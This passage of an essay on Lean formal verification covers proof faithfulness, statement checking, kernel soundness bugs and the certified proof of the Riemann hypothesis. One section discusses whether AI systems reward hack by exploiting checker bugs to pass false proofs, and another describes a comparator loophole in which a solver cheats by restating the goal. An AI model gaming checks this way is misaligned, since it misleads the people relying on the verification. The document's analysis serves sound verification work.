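They gave the incorrect proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. The theorem is true, but the submitted argument is still wrong. Similarly, someone who asked an AI system to formalise Kempe's 1879 paper might receive a valid proof of the four-colour theorem like Gonthier's, but Kempe's own argument would still be wrong.

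Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel doesn't check whether a proof follows the paper's. A model asked to produce code that compiles will repair or replace a faulty step in the paper's proof if it can. This helps anyone who wants to know whether the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI proved that a smooth flow under a smooth external force can break down in finite time. Both mismatches concern steps inside the proof. The theorem's formal statement is fine, since OpenAI took it from FormalConjectures and changed only technical details such as notation.

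One estimate is about functions on a torus, meaning functions of two variables that repeat in both directions. Let N be the operator that differentiates such a function along the fixed direction v = (√2 − 1, 1). Its inverse, N⁻¹, recovers a function from its derivative in that direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F by the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the corresponding Lean theorems require m + 5.

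The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. One can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. Up to constant factors, the sizes work out as follows:

1. Inverting N divides each wave by v·k, which can be small but not too small, so this costs at most a factor of 1 + |k|.
2. Taking m derivatives costs a further factor of (1 + |k|)ᵐ.
3. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave of frequency k has size at most (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.
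4. Multiplying these gives (1 + |k|)⁻³, and the sum of this over all pairs of whole numbers is finite.

The Lean proof makes the terms shrink like the fourth power instead of the third, which uses one more derivative. In two dimensions any power above the second is enough, so the paper's argument works here, and the Lean version merely proves less than it could. The complete formal proof does not need the sharper estimate.

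The other mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions with the same data must coincide, the paper bounds a term involving the pressure by a quantity that measures the size of their difference. The closest Lean theorem gives a different bound, which also depends on how steeply the difference varies, and its proof uses another method. Neither bound obviously implies the other.

So Lean has not certified OpenAI's written proof. Anyone who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate or the paper's pressure bound has to check it by reading, as with any other preprint. This does not mean that the theorem is false, or even that the written proof contains a mistake. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. In its repository, OpenAI promises to formalise the papers' "results", which is a narrower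 promise than formalising their arguments.

Formalisers can aim to make the proof faithful as well as the statement. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, formalised the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* sentence by sentence. They require the formal steps to cover the whole written proof in Euclid's order, each step to match a single assertion and have the same meaning, and each result he cites to be available where he uses it. This exposed at least 52 gaps in the written proofs, including two mistakes in the translated text. The method still needs human experts to judge whether the meanings match, and Euclid's propositions are far shorter than research papers. Mao and colleagues also argue that complete faithfulness is impossible, because a formal proof has to fill gaps that the author left.

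### Why no translator can be perfect

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully. Their example is an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials. For each one, the book defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation, built from the polynomial and n, has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

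The remark is trivial if r exists. But for some polynomials the equation has a solution for every n, so there is no such smallest number r, and the text refers to nothing. A faithful translator would have to notice this and decline to translate.

No program can do so in every case. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem shows that polynomials with nine unknowns can encode computer programs, so that the equation for n has a solution exactly when a given program eventually stops on input n. The number in the textbook therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Turing proved that no program can always decide whether a program stops on one given input, which is called the halting problem. Deciding whether the number exists is harder, because even a machine that could answer every halting question could not always do it. There is no limit to how hard more elaborate versions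 of the example can get.

The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on how often translations go wrong in practice. It concerns a translator that must answer every question in an infinite family without a mistake, which human mathematicians could not do either. People verified the seL4 kernel despite the halting problem, because they only had to prove things about one program. A translator can also avoid the difficulty by writing "if such an n exists, then …", or by asking the author to prove that one exists. The errors that reviewers actually find, such as a forgotten zero or an empty set, do not require anyone to solve an undecidable problem.

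The example does show a practical risk in translating statements into Lean. Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n always has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the textbook's number does not exist. A Lean translation still compiles, with n = 0 and r = 1, and proves the identity for a number the book never defined.

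### Checking the statement

The most direct remedy is to run comparator against a statement that someone other than the prover wrote. FormalConjectures is useful for this because people had vetted its statements before anyone announced a proof. As well as the Navier–Stokes statement, it supplied the one used to check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomial maps. Vetting can still miss errors. The repository's version of Erdős Problem 124 at first included an unintended extra hypothesis, and it was only luck that the AI system's proof did not use it.

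With Comparator, readers still have to trust the file that contains the statement, and Lean's reference manual lists human error and misleading presentation in that file among the remaining risks. OpenAI's code for Lech's conjecture is in a folder of comparator challenges, so a proof can pass the comparison and still cover only the corollary. Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, gives the example of a challenge to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to X, where the solver is supposed to replace X with "true" or "false" but can cheat by replacing it with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The developers therefore require a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person. Comparison can also be too strict. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute cautioned that tools of this kind sometimes reject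 a proof over a tiny difference in syntax (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

If no trusted statement exists, a language model can compare the Lean code with the source. In back-translation, one model turns the code into plain English without seeing the comments, and another compares the result with the original. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines back-translation with a model's direct comparison and two kinds of mechanical check, and tests the combination on three collections of statements that people had labelled correct or wrong. The miss rates below come from its counts of wrong statements that were accepted.

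| Collection | Wrong / correct statements | All checks combined: miss rate, false alarm rate | GPT-5.5 alone | Opus 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 289 / 182 | 1.7%, 45.1% | 9.7%, 17.6% | 24.9%, 12.1% |
| Beyond Compilation | 106 / 245 | 2.8%, 38.4% | 9.4%, 11.4% | 22.6%, 3.3% |
| ProofNet | 204 / 163 | 6.9%, 14.7% | 12.7%, 8.0% | 21.6%, 0.6% |

The combination misses fewer errors than either model alone but raises many more false alarms, which someone has to check. Its results on special functions may overstate its accuracy, because Mei and Douglas developed it on that material and made some of the wrong statements by altering correct ones. The labels are also imperfect, since after review Mei and Douglas would relabel as correct two of the three "wrong" statements from Beyond Compilation that the combination accepted. Both models are older than the best ones available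 now.

The numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. All 41 statements from Beyond Compilation that it flagged despite a "correct" label had real defects. One gives a bound for every function f that is well behaved on the unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. For f(z) = eᶻ, one case of the bound becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails for any constant C when z is close enough to 0 but not equal to it. Every language model in the comparison accepted the Lean version because it translated the source faithfully and the fault was in the mathematics. But a numerical check can't handle most definitions, limits or infinite sums, and it easily misses a formal statement that covers a smaller range than the original.

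The vacuity check looks for contradictory hypotheses by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and testing whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion. The check exposed a faulty theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics. The source lists the zeros in order of distance from the origin, but the Lean version required their real parts to increase along the list. Among the zeros with positive real parts, those real parts get arbitrarily close to 0, so none of these zeros can come first in such a list. The statement had passed back-translation and every model judge. However, the full check needs a finished proof and can miss a contradiction that the proof does not use.

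A formaliser can also test a definition by proving consequences it should have. After defining prime numbers, for example, one can prove that 2 and 3 satisfy the definition and that 1 and 4 do not. *Formal Conjectures* counts 2,144 such tests, and its maintainers regularly run AI provers that try to refute the conjectures as well as prove them. When they inspect what the provers have solved, they mostly find misformalisations. Trying a = b = c = 0 would have exposed the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but such tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

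Adding more AI reviewers does not replace these checks. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who looked at one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. For similar reasons, *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalising textbooks and papers, treats a human expert's audit as the only real test of a statement.

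Human review has limits as well, as the 11 mistakes in AnnalsChallenge show. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, a person found errors that an AI system had missed. Three false statements survived several rounds of review by the system that was trying to prove them. The system kept reporting an unfinished proof and proposing bigger rewrites until the person constructed counterexamples.

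## Whether the checking software can accept a false proof

A reader who has confirmed that a formal statement is the right one still depends on the software that accepted its proof. The trusted base of a check is everything that must be right for the result to mean what people take it to mean. Apart from the statement, the trusted base of a Lean proof includes:

1. the logic, meaning the rules that determine which steps are valid
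2. the kernel's code, which applies those rules
3. the compiler, which turns the code into instructions for a processor
4. the runtime, which manages memory, text and large numbers while the kernel runs
5. the operating system and the hardware.

A flaw in the logic is the most serious kind, because valid steps then lead to a contradiction and even a perfect checker accepts them. Gottlob Frege's system had such a flaw. It allowed Bertrand Russell to define the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it is not. A second checker written by other programmers would not help with this kind of flaw, but it has a good chance of rejecting a false proof if the rules are sound and the kernel's code applies one of them wrongly.

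The lower layers, such as the compiler and runtime, can fail too. In November 2025 Lean's compiler mishandled the simple expression 0 − x for one type of whole number, and a user in the Zulip Chat Archive remarked that the bug was easy to find. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a memory error in the runtime that a malformed 156-byte file could trigger. The error was present in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. A proof that a program is correct does not cover errors like these, much as Fetzer warned.

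A runtime fault can even make a false theorem look proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The fault was in a routine that extracts a piece of a longer text. By exploiting it, the company got Lean's editor to display its blue check marks next to a nonsensical short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the kernel had no bug.

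### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 the fault was in the kernel. According to the Collatz conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive searches had found no exception.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry" and passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

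Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so the argument had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture and could just as easily have "proved" the conjecture. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. They released a corrected version the same day.

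The bug affected inductive types, whose definitions list the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A definition is nested if it refers to the type being defined inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler form. In certain cases the translation dropped part of the definition, and the kernel never checked that part.

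Nobody would have run into this bug by writing ordinary Lean, because the part of Lean that processes an author's text performs the missing check. The false proof came from a program that passed its definition directly to the kernel. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the code, not in the theory behind Lean.

Nanoda checked the part that the kernel did not, but its older version failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. The false proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file. Another checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its treatment of inductive types was adapted from the kernel's.

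Kumar believes the two bugs were found so close together by coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. Some evidence for this had come on 22 July, when Lean's developers fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that bug did not affect people who checked proofs with comparator, the tool that rebuilds a submitted proof in isolation. The Collatz bug did affect them, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

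Some users proposed restricting the programs that can construct Lean definitions, so that nobody could express this attack. De Moura called the idea misguided. An attacker can bypass that part of Lean, so the kernel has to reject bad input without relying on other software to filter it.

### More bugs in August

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes, and de Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda had caught all of the mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three of the six mistakes as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness bug and two as not known to threaten soundness. Only one of the three definite soundness bugs could get a false proof past comparator, so nanoda was clearly needed only in that case.

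Selsam later reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with OpenAI's internal models. One arose from how the kernel decides whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test sometimes misses an equality, which is safe in itself. But the kernel also combined earlier results, so the outcome of a comparison could depend on which comparisons it had already made. An OpenAI agent used this to construct two false proofs, and nanoda rejected both.

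The next bug was in the kernel's test of whether an expression is a statement. The test could return "no" for an ill-formed expression that the kernel should have rejected, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard. This time, current versions of both the kernel and Nanoda accepted the same false proof, although the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that the developers believe lean4lean does not have the bug.

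The remaining fault was in the runtime, which counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory. The counter could overflow, like a mileage counter rolling over to zero, and the runtime could then reuse memory that the kernel still needed. This fault did not affect Nanoda, which does not run on Lean's runtime. The developers also stopped using old versions of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in those versions could produce wrong results in rare cases.

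The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that all three of Selsam's later attacks need deliberately constructed input. They therefore pose little danger to a mathematician who checks their own work, but they matter to anyone who receives proofs from an untrusted source, such as an AI system.

### The record of Coq and Isabelle

Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who began developing Isabelle, writes on his blog, Machine Logic, that several in Coq came from how the kernel handled pattern matching in recursive functions. He says that Isabelle has had few, though more than the related systems HOL Light and HOL4.

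Even small kernels contain operations that are easy to get wrong. In a discussion with Matthias Schmalz on the Isabelle mailing list, one developer estimated that most HOL systems, and perhaps all, had at some time struggled with operations such as substitution, which replaces a variable with an expression. For example, for every number x, there is some number y different from x. If a program carelessly replaces x with y, it produces the false statement that some number y is different from itself. A correct program has to rename one of the variables first.

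A fault outside the kernel can also mislead a reader. Isabelle's command for checking a whole project is supposed to reject unfinished proofs, but in the December 2025 version it stopped doing so by default because of a confusion between two settings. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) reports that the developers replaced that version in January. Anyone who had treated a successful build as evidence of a complete proof could have been wrong, even though the fault was not in Isabelle's logic.

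These records do not show which system is safest, because the number of known bugs depends partly on how hard people have looked. In the summer of 2026, people looked unusually hard at Lean. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that bugs turned up in other proof assistants then too.

Paulson told the same mailing list that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs" in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. His experience is good evidence about honest users, who have no reason to look for a bug in the kernel, but much weaker evidence about submissions from someone who wants a false proof to pass. Tjark Weber similarly observed, in an exchange with Makarius, that Isabelle and other proof assistants had developed among people who typically act in good faith.

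### Whether a second checker is worth having

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson argued on Machine Logic that Lean's practice of storing detailed proofs was partly to blame. He compared it to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through, and in the Collatz episode nanoda had failed too.

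Paulson also argued that systems with stored proofs tend to build too much into their kernels. Lean's kernel has its own rules for inductive types, including nested ones. Isabelle constructs such types from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. Paulson borrowed a phrase from Russell, who had compared postulating what one wants to theft and deriving it to "honest toil". Deriving the types is tedious, but because it happens outside the kernel, a mistake leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem.

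De Moura's account of the same episode is more favourable to independent checkers. Fooling both programs took two separate bugs, and one of them already had a fix. He concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both programs up to date.

Later events weakened Paulson's claim about independent checkers. Nanoda rejected the two false proofs that relied on the kernel's stored comparisons, so there are now clear cases in which a second checker caught what the kernel had accepted. However, those proofs came from a deliberate search, not from a mathematician's submission. De Moura's claim of 1 August that nanoda caught all the further bugs was soon out of date, because nanoda missed one found later that month.

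Paulson's argument about kernel size has held up better. The Collatz bug and several of the later fixes concerned inductive types, which he would move out of the kernel. But a small kernel also needs a compiler and a runtime, so it would not have protected against a fault like the overflowing counter. A separate checker that runs on different software does help with such faults.

### Checkers with a correctness proof

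Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years but had not finished. On 30 July Breitner tried a shortcut, asking Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step in set theory as it ran. Each proof it accepted would then come with its own justification, even if nobody had proved anything about the program as a whole.

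After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. Breitner abandoned it but kept a by-product, a tool that builds complicated inductive types from a few basic ones and proves that they behave correctly. That tool also caught both false proofs based on stored comparisons.

His next checker, con-leche, has a proof about the program itself. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The announcement, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), calls it the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent.

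The proof uses a model, which interprets everything in Lean as a set. An object of a type becomes a member of that type's set. A statement is a type and its proofs are objects of that type, so each proof becomes a member of the statement's set. The set for False is empty. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has such a model. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible if set theory is consistent.

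This rules out programming mistakes in the checker that would let a contradiction through. The same model also answers doubts about the logic by showing that the rules con-leche applies do not contradict one another. Even with this extra assurance, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

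Con-leche is a Lean program, so its users must still trust Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce this dependence, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, called con-ron, correctly follows con-leche's method of checking. Running both programs protects against an error in Lean's compiler or runtime unless Rust's compiler or runtime has a matching error.

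### Why the circularity is not vicious

Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, its replacement. This check may seem pointless because the official kernel has a history of bugs, particularly since an AI system wrote both con-leche and the proof.

A different program was the first to accept con-leche's proof, and anyone can test it again with nanoda or another checker. The objection would be decisive if only con-leche had accepted the proof, because a program that accepts every file would also accept a "proof" that it never makes mistakes.

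Suppose con-leche has a bug that lets it accept a proof of False. If set theory is consistent, the theorem about con-leche is then false, so the official kernel accepted a false proof of it. The bugs found in August required specially constructed input, so the official kernel would very probably have rejected Claude's proof if it contained an honest mistake. A dishonest author would have had to hide a flaw in con-leche and also hide an attack on the official kernel in the proof. If other checkers were run on the proof, the attack would have to work on them too.

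The arrangement also lets reviewers concentrate on a single document, the proof about con-leche. When people rely on the official kernel alone, every new submission is another chance to exploit an unknown bug in it. Someone who later submits a theorem to con-leche cannot change the proof about con-leche, so the reviewers' work on that proof supports every later check.

Some assumptions are unavoidable. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so Lean could not fully guarantee its own logic. The proof about con-leche assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. As with any other theorem, someone must also read the formal statement and confirm that "consistent" means what was intended.

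Lean now comes with four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. One command runs all four on a project, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption. In October de Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to take a few more months. By 3 December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theory needed for that verification, though nobody had published it. He also counted 36 checkers in the Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing and comparing them.

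### Whether AI systems attack the checker

On Xena, Buzzard describes a sceptical view that we learn little from Lean verification, because the kernel may contain more bugs and AI systems will "reward hack", or satisfy the test without doing the intended work. He considers this too pessimistic, but he also rejects the view that a paper must be correct if it comes with Lean code.

Breitner calls the worry about AI agents theoretical. He wrote in December that he had not seen one try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The apparent exceptions were publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. OpenAI's agent did construct false proofs in August, but as part of a deliberate search for bugs.

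His observation is reassuring but limited, since a successful attack might go unnoticed. A false proof of a famous conjecture would attract scrutiny at once, but a false lemma in an obscure paper might not. Stored proofs can be rechecked, though, so if a file depends on a bug that nobody knew about, a corrected kernel can reject it later.

Rechecking a proof with a second checker is hardest for the largest projects, which are also the ones people are least able to read. The Lean code for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem exceeds 50 million lines, and some users propose libraries of more than a billion. De Moura concedes that the current method of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. His team is working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

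## A proof checked before anyone had read it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof since 1859. His consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. A day later mathematicians knew that it was correct, although nobody had read it.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Riemann studied its extension to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that if this is true, the number of primes up to n differs by roughly √n at most from the number expected if each integer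 x independently had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. For n equal to a trillion, that is a difference of at most about a million in a count of 38 billion.

Alpöge had a written version, but he considered it unreadable and thought posting it would be inappropriate. He first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the text has about 60,000 pages. Even the 300 pages of the Kepler proof had been too much for its referees, so ordinary refereeing was impossible. Alpöge also admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics the argument uses.

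### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Sutherland then ran further checks and posted the results as they came in. The table is based on his page, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), as it stood that evening, with times in UTC.

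| Check | Result | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors, by 16:43 | Missing code and steps that Lean rejects |
| List the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's three standard ones | A "sorry" or an extra assumption |
| Compare the copy of Mathlib with the official one | 8,322 files identical, byte for byte | A doctored definition, such as an altered zeta function |
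| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | No rejections, by about 18:17 | A theorem that entered the files without passing the kernel |
| Run nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | All three accepted, by about 21:55 | A bug that only the official kernel has |
| Compare the theorems with separately written statements | All five match | A proof of some other theorem |

For the last check, volunteers had put the statements in a file that imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could change their meaning.

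Some runs ended without a verdict. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types, so Sutherland had to build a newer con-leche. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them when he raised the limit. These results do not count against the proof. A checker should decline what it cannot handle rather than let it through unchecked, as Lean's kernel did in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

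The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The post answers the four questions about AI-written proofs that Buzzard had published on Xena eight days before the release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Con-ron had accepted it, and so had several checkers that outsiders had written in other programming languages. These programs worked on the export, which contains definitions and proofs but no executable code, so a malicious script hidden in the source files could not have interfered with them.

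The proof's export takes up about 62 gigabytes, but con-leche, which Breitner had just finished, checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

Claude helped with the checking as well as the proof. It wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Nobody has to take Claude's word for the outcome, though, because Sutherland published the logs and the exported proof, and other people got the same results on their own computers.

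Aaronson had bet on the proof before the communities certified it. He thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove something false, but he saw no sign of that here. He also pointed out that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. In OpenAI's October release, this comparison is weak evidence. One sign error caused all three withdrawals, so there was one mistake among about 400 manuscripts without Lean code and none among about 325 with some. If mistakes were equally common in both groups, the manuscripts with Lean code would still have none about 44% of the time. The checks on the Riemann proof itself are much better evidence than this track record.

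### Why this was a favourable case

Mathlib's two-line statement of the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the true zeta function is undefined there and Lean's version has only a default value.

Those two lines are correct only if the zeta function they use is defined correctly. A careless author might have defined it as the infinite sum for every s. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and Lean assigns the default value 0 to a sum that does not converge. The function would then be zero at 0.3, at 0.7 and almost everywhere else to the left of 1, so the "Riemann hypothesis" would be false and therefore impossible to prove. A definition that gave the function too few zeros would be more dangerous, because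 it would make the theorem easier to prove.

Mathlib protects well against both. Loeffler (2023) announced in *Riemann zeta* a formal proof that the zeta function extends to the complex plane and has the symmetry that Riemann found. A later addition to the library, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, proves that the function equals the usual sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Complex analysis allows only one function with both properties, so any definition that satisfies these two theorems gives the right zeros, and a reader who trusts the theorems doesn't have to study the definition.

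The same addition included the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, "just for fun". Nobody was trying to prove it in Lean at the time. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the work in a journal. By then, Loeffler and Stoll had also used these functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a further sign that the definitions are right. The statement had been public for years, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof.

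Very few AI-written proofs have all these advantages. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, depends on thousands of lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Most theorems are also too obscure for dozens of people to spend a weekend recompiling their proofs. And the Riemann hypothesis already seemed likely to be true, since extensive computer searches had found no counterexample. A proof of a surprising claim would deserve more suspicion after the same checks.

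Torres notes that the lack of a paper avoided the problem with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, where the Lean code did not match the written argument.

### The generalised hypothesis and a shorter proof

Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Alpöge's code proves five theorems, but the communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis itself. The others include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function with each term weighted according to a remainder. For example, if the weight is +1 for numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, −1 for those that leave remainder 3 and 0 for even numbers, the sum is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. Under the generalised hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros of all these functions lie on the same line. It follows that primes with remainder 1 and primes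 with remainder 3 are almost equally common, again with an error of about √n.

Sutherland's checks cover all five theorems, as do those in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, recompiled the whole project, listed its axioms and ran both Lean's kernel and nanoda. By 21 November he had found no errors. He also printed the five formal statements with an explanation, which no comparison tool can supply, of why they mean what they should.

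On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed comparator and six kernels. He ran comparator without its sandbox, which his university's computers did not allow, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result. The new version reworks the old argument, so it is not an independent proof. Its main benefit is that people could conceivably read it, since it is about half as long as the formal proof of the odd-order theorem. An edition meant to be more readable has about 300,000 lines.

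### Certified but not digested

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results, announced on 20 November, by how well people had "digested" them. All three relied heavily on AI, and Alpöge was an author of each.

Tao put a theorem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, first. The theorem is that a smooth flow can break down in finite time with no outside force, and its authors had written a proof that people can read. The same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, came second. Its paper is readable only in a technical sense, but the strategy is clear. The authors compute an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The generalised Riemann hypothesis came last because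 its proof existed only in Lean.

All three results came with a Lean formalisation, so a list of certified theorems would not distinguish them. Certifying a theorem is separate from understanding it, and understanding can be divided into knowing why the theorem is true and being able to reuse the ideas in its proof.

Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even to someone who never reads its proof. Gary Miller and Eric Bach showed decades ago that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, every odd composite number n fails Miller's primality test for some base no larger than 2(ln n)². Trying every base up to that limit therefore settles whether n is prime, without the random choices that Rabin later added to the test and without any need to trust whoever chose the bases. The number 2,047 passes for every base that is a power of two, but its limit is 116 and it fails for base 3. For a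 number of 100 digits the limit is about 106,000. Since 2002 mathematicians have also had a test that needs no unproved hypothesis, but it is slower.

After the certification, Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and its second draft had 265 pages. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. Readers can follow these steps, but for the hypotheses they depend on the Lean proof and on Rubinstein having translated its contents correctly.

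Mathematicians can reuse the ideas in a proof only once somebody has extracted them. According to Alpöge, the proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem about curves. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes m times at each of the N points he wanted to count. If the polynomial has degree d, then Nm is at most d, so N is at most d/m, and a large m gives a good bound. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing many times. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. A number theorist could try that idea on other problems, but would struggle to find it in 17 million lines of code.

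Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. That work has started, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Tao had argued at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer that such work should get more credit and the race to be first should get less. He especially values giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. This is close to Thurston's view of what mathematics is for.

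### What a supervisor needs

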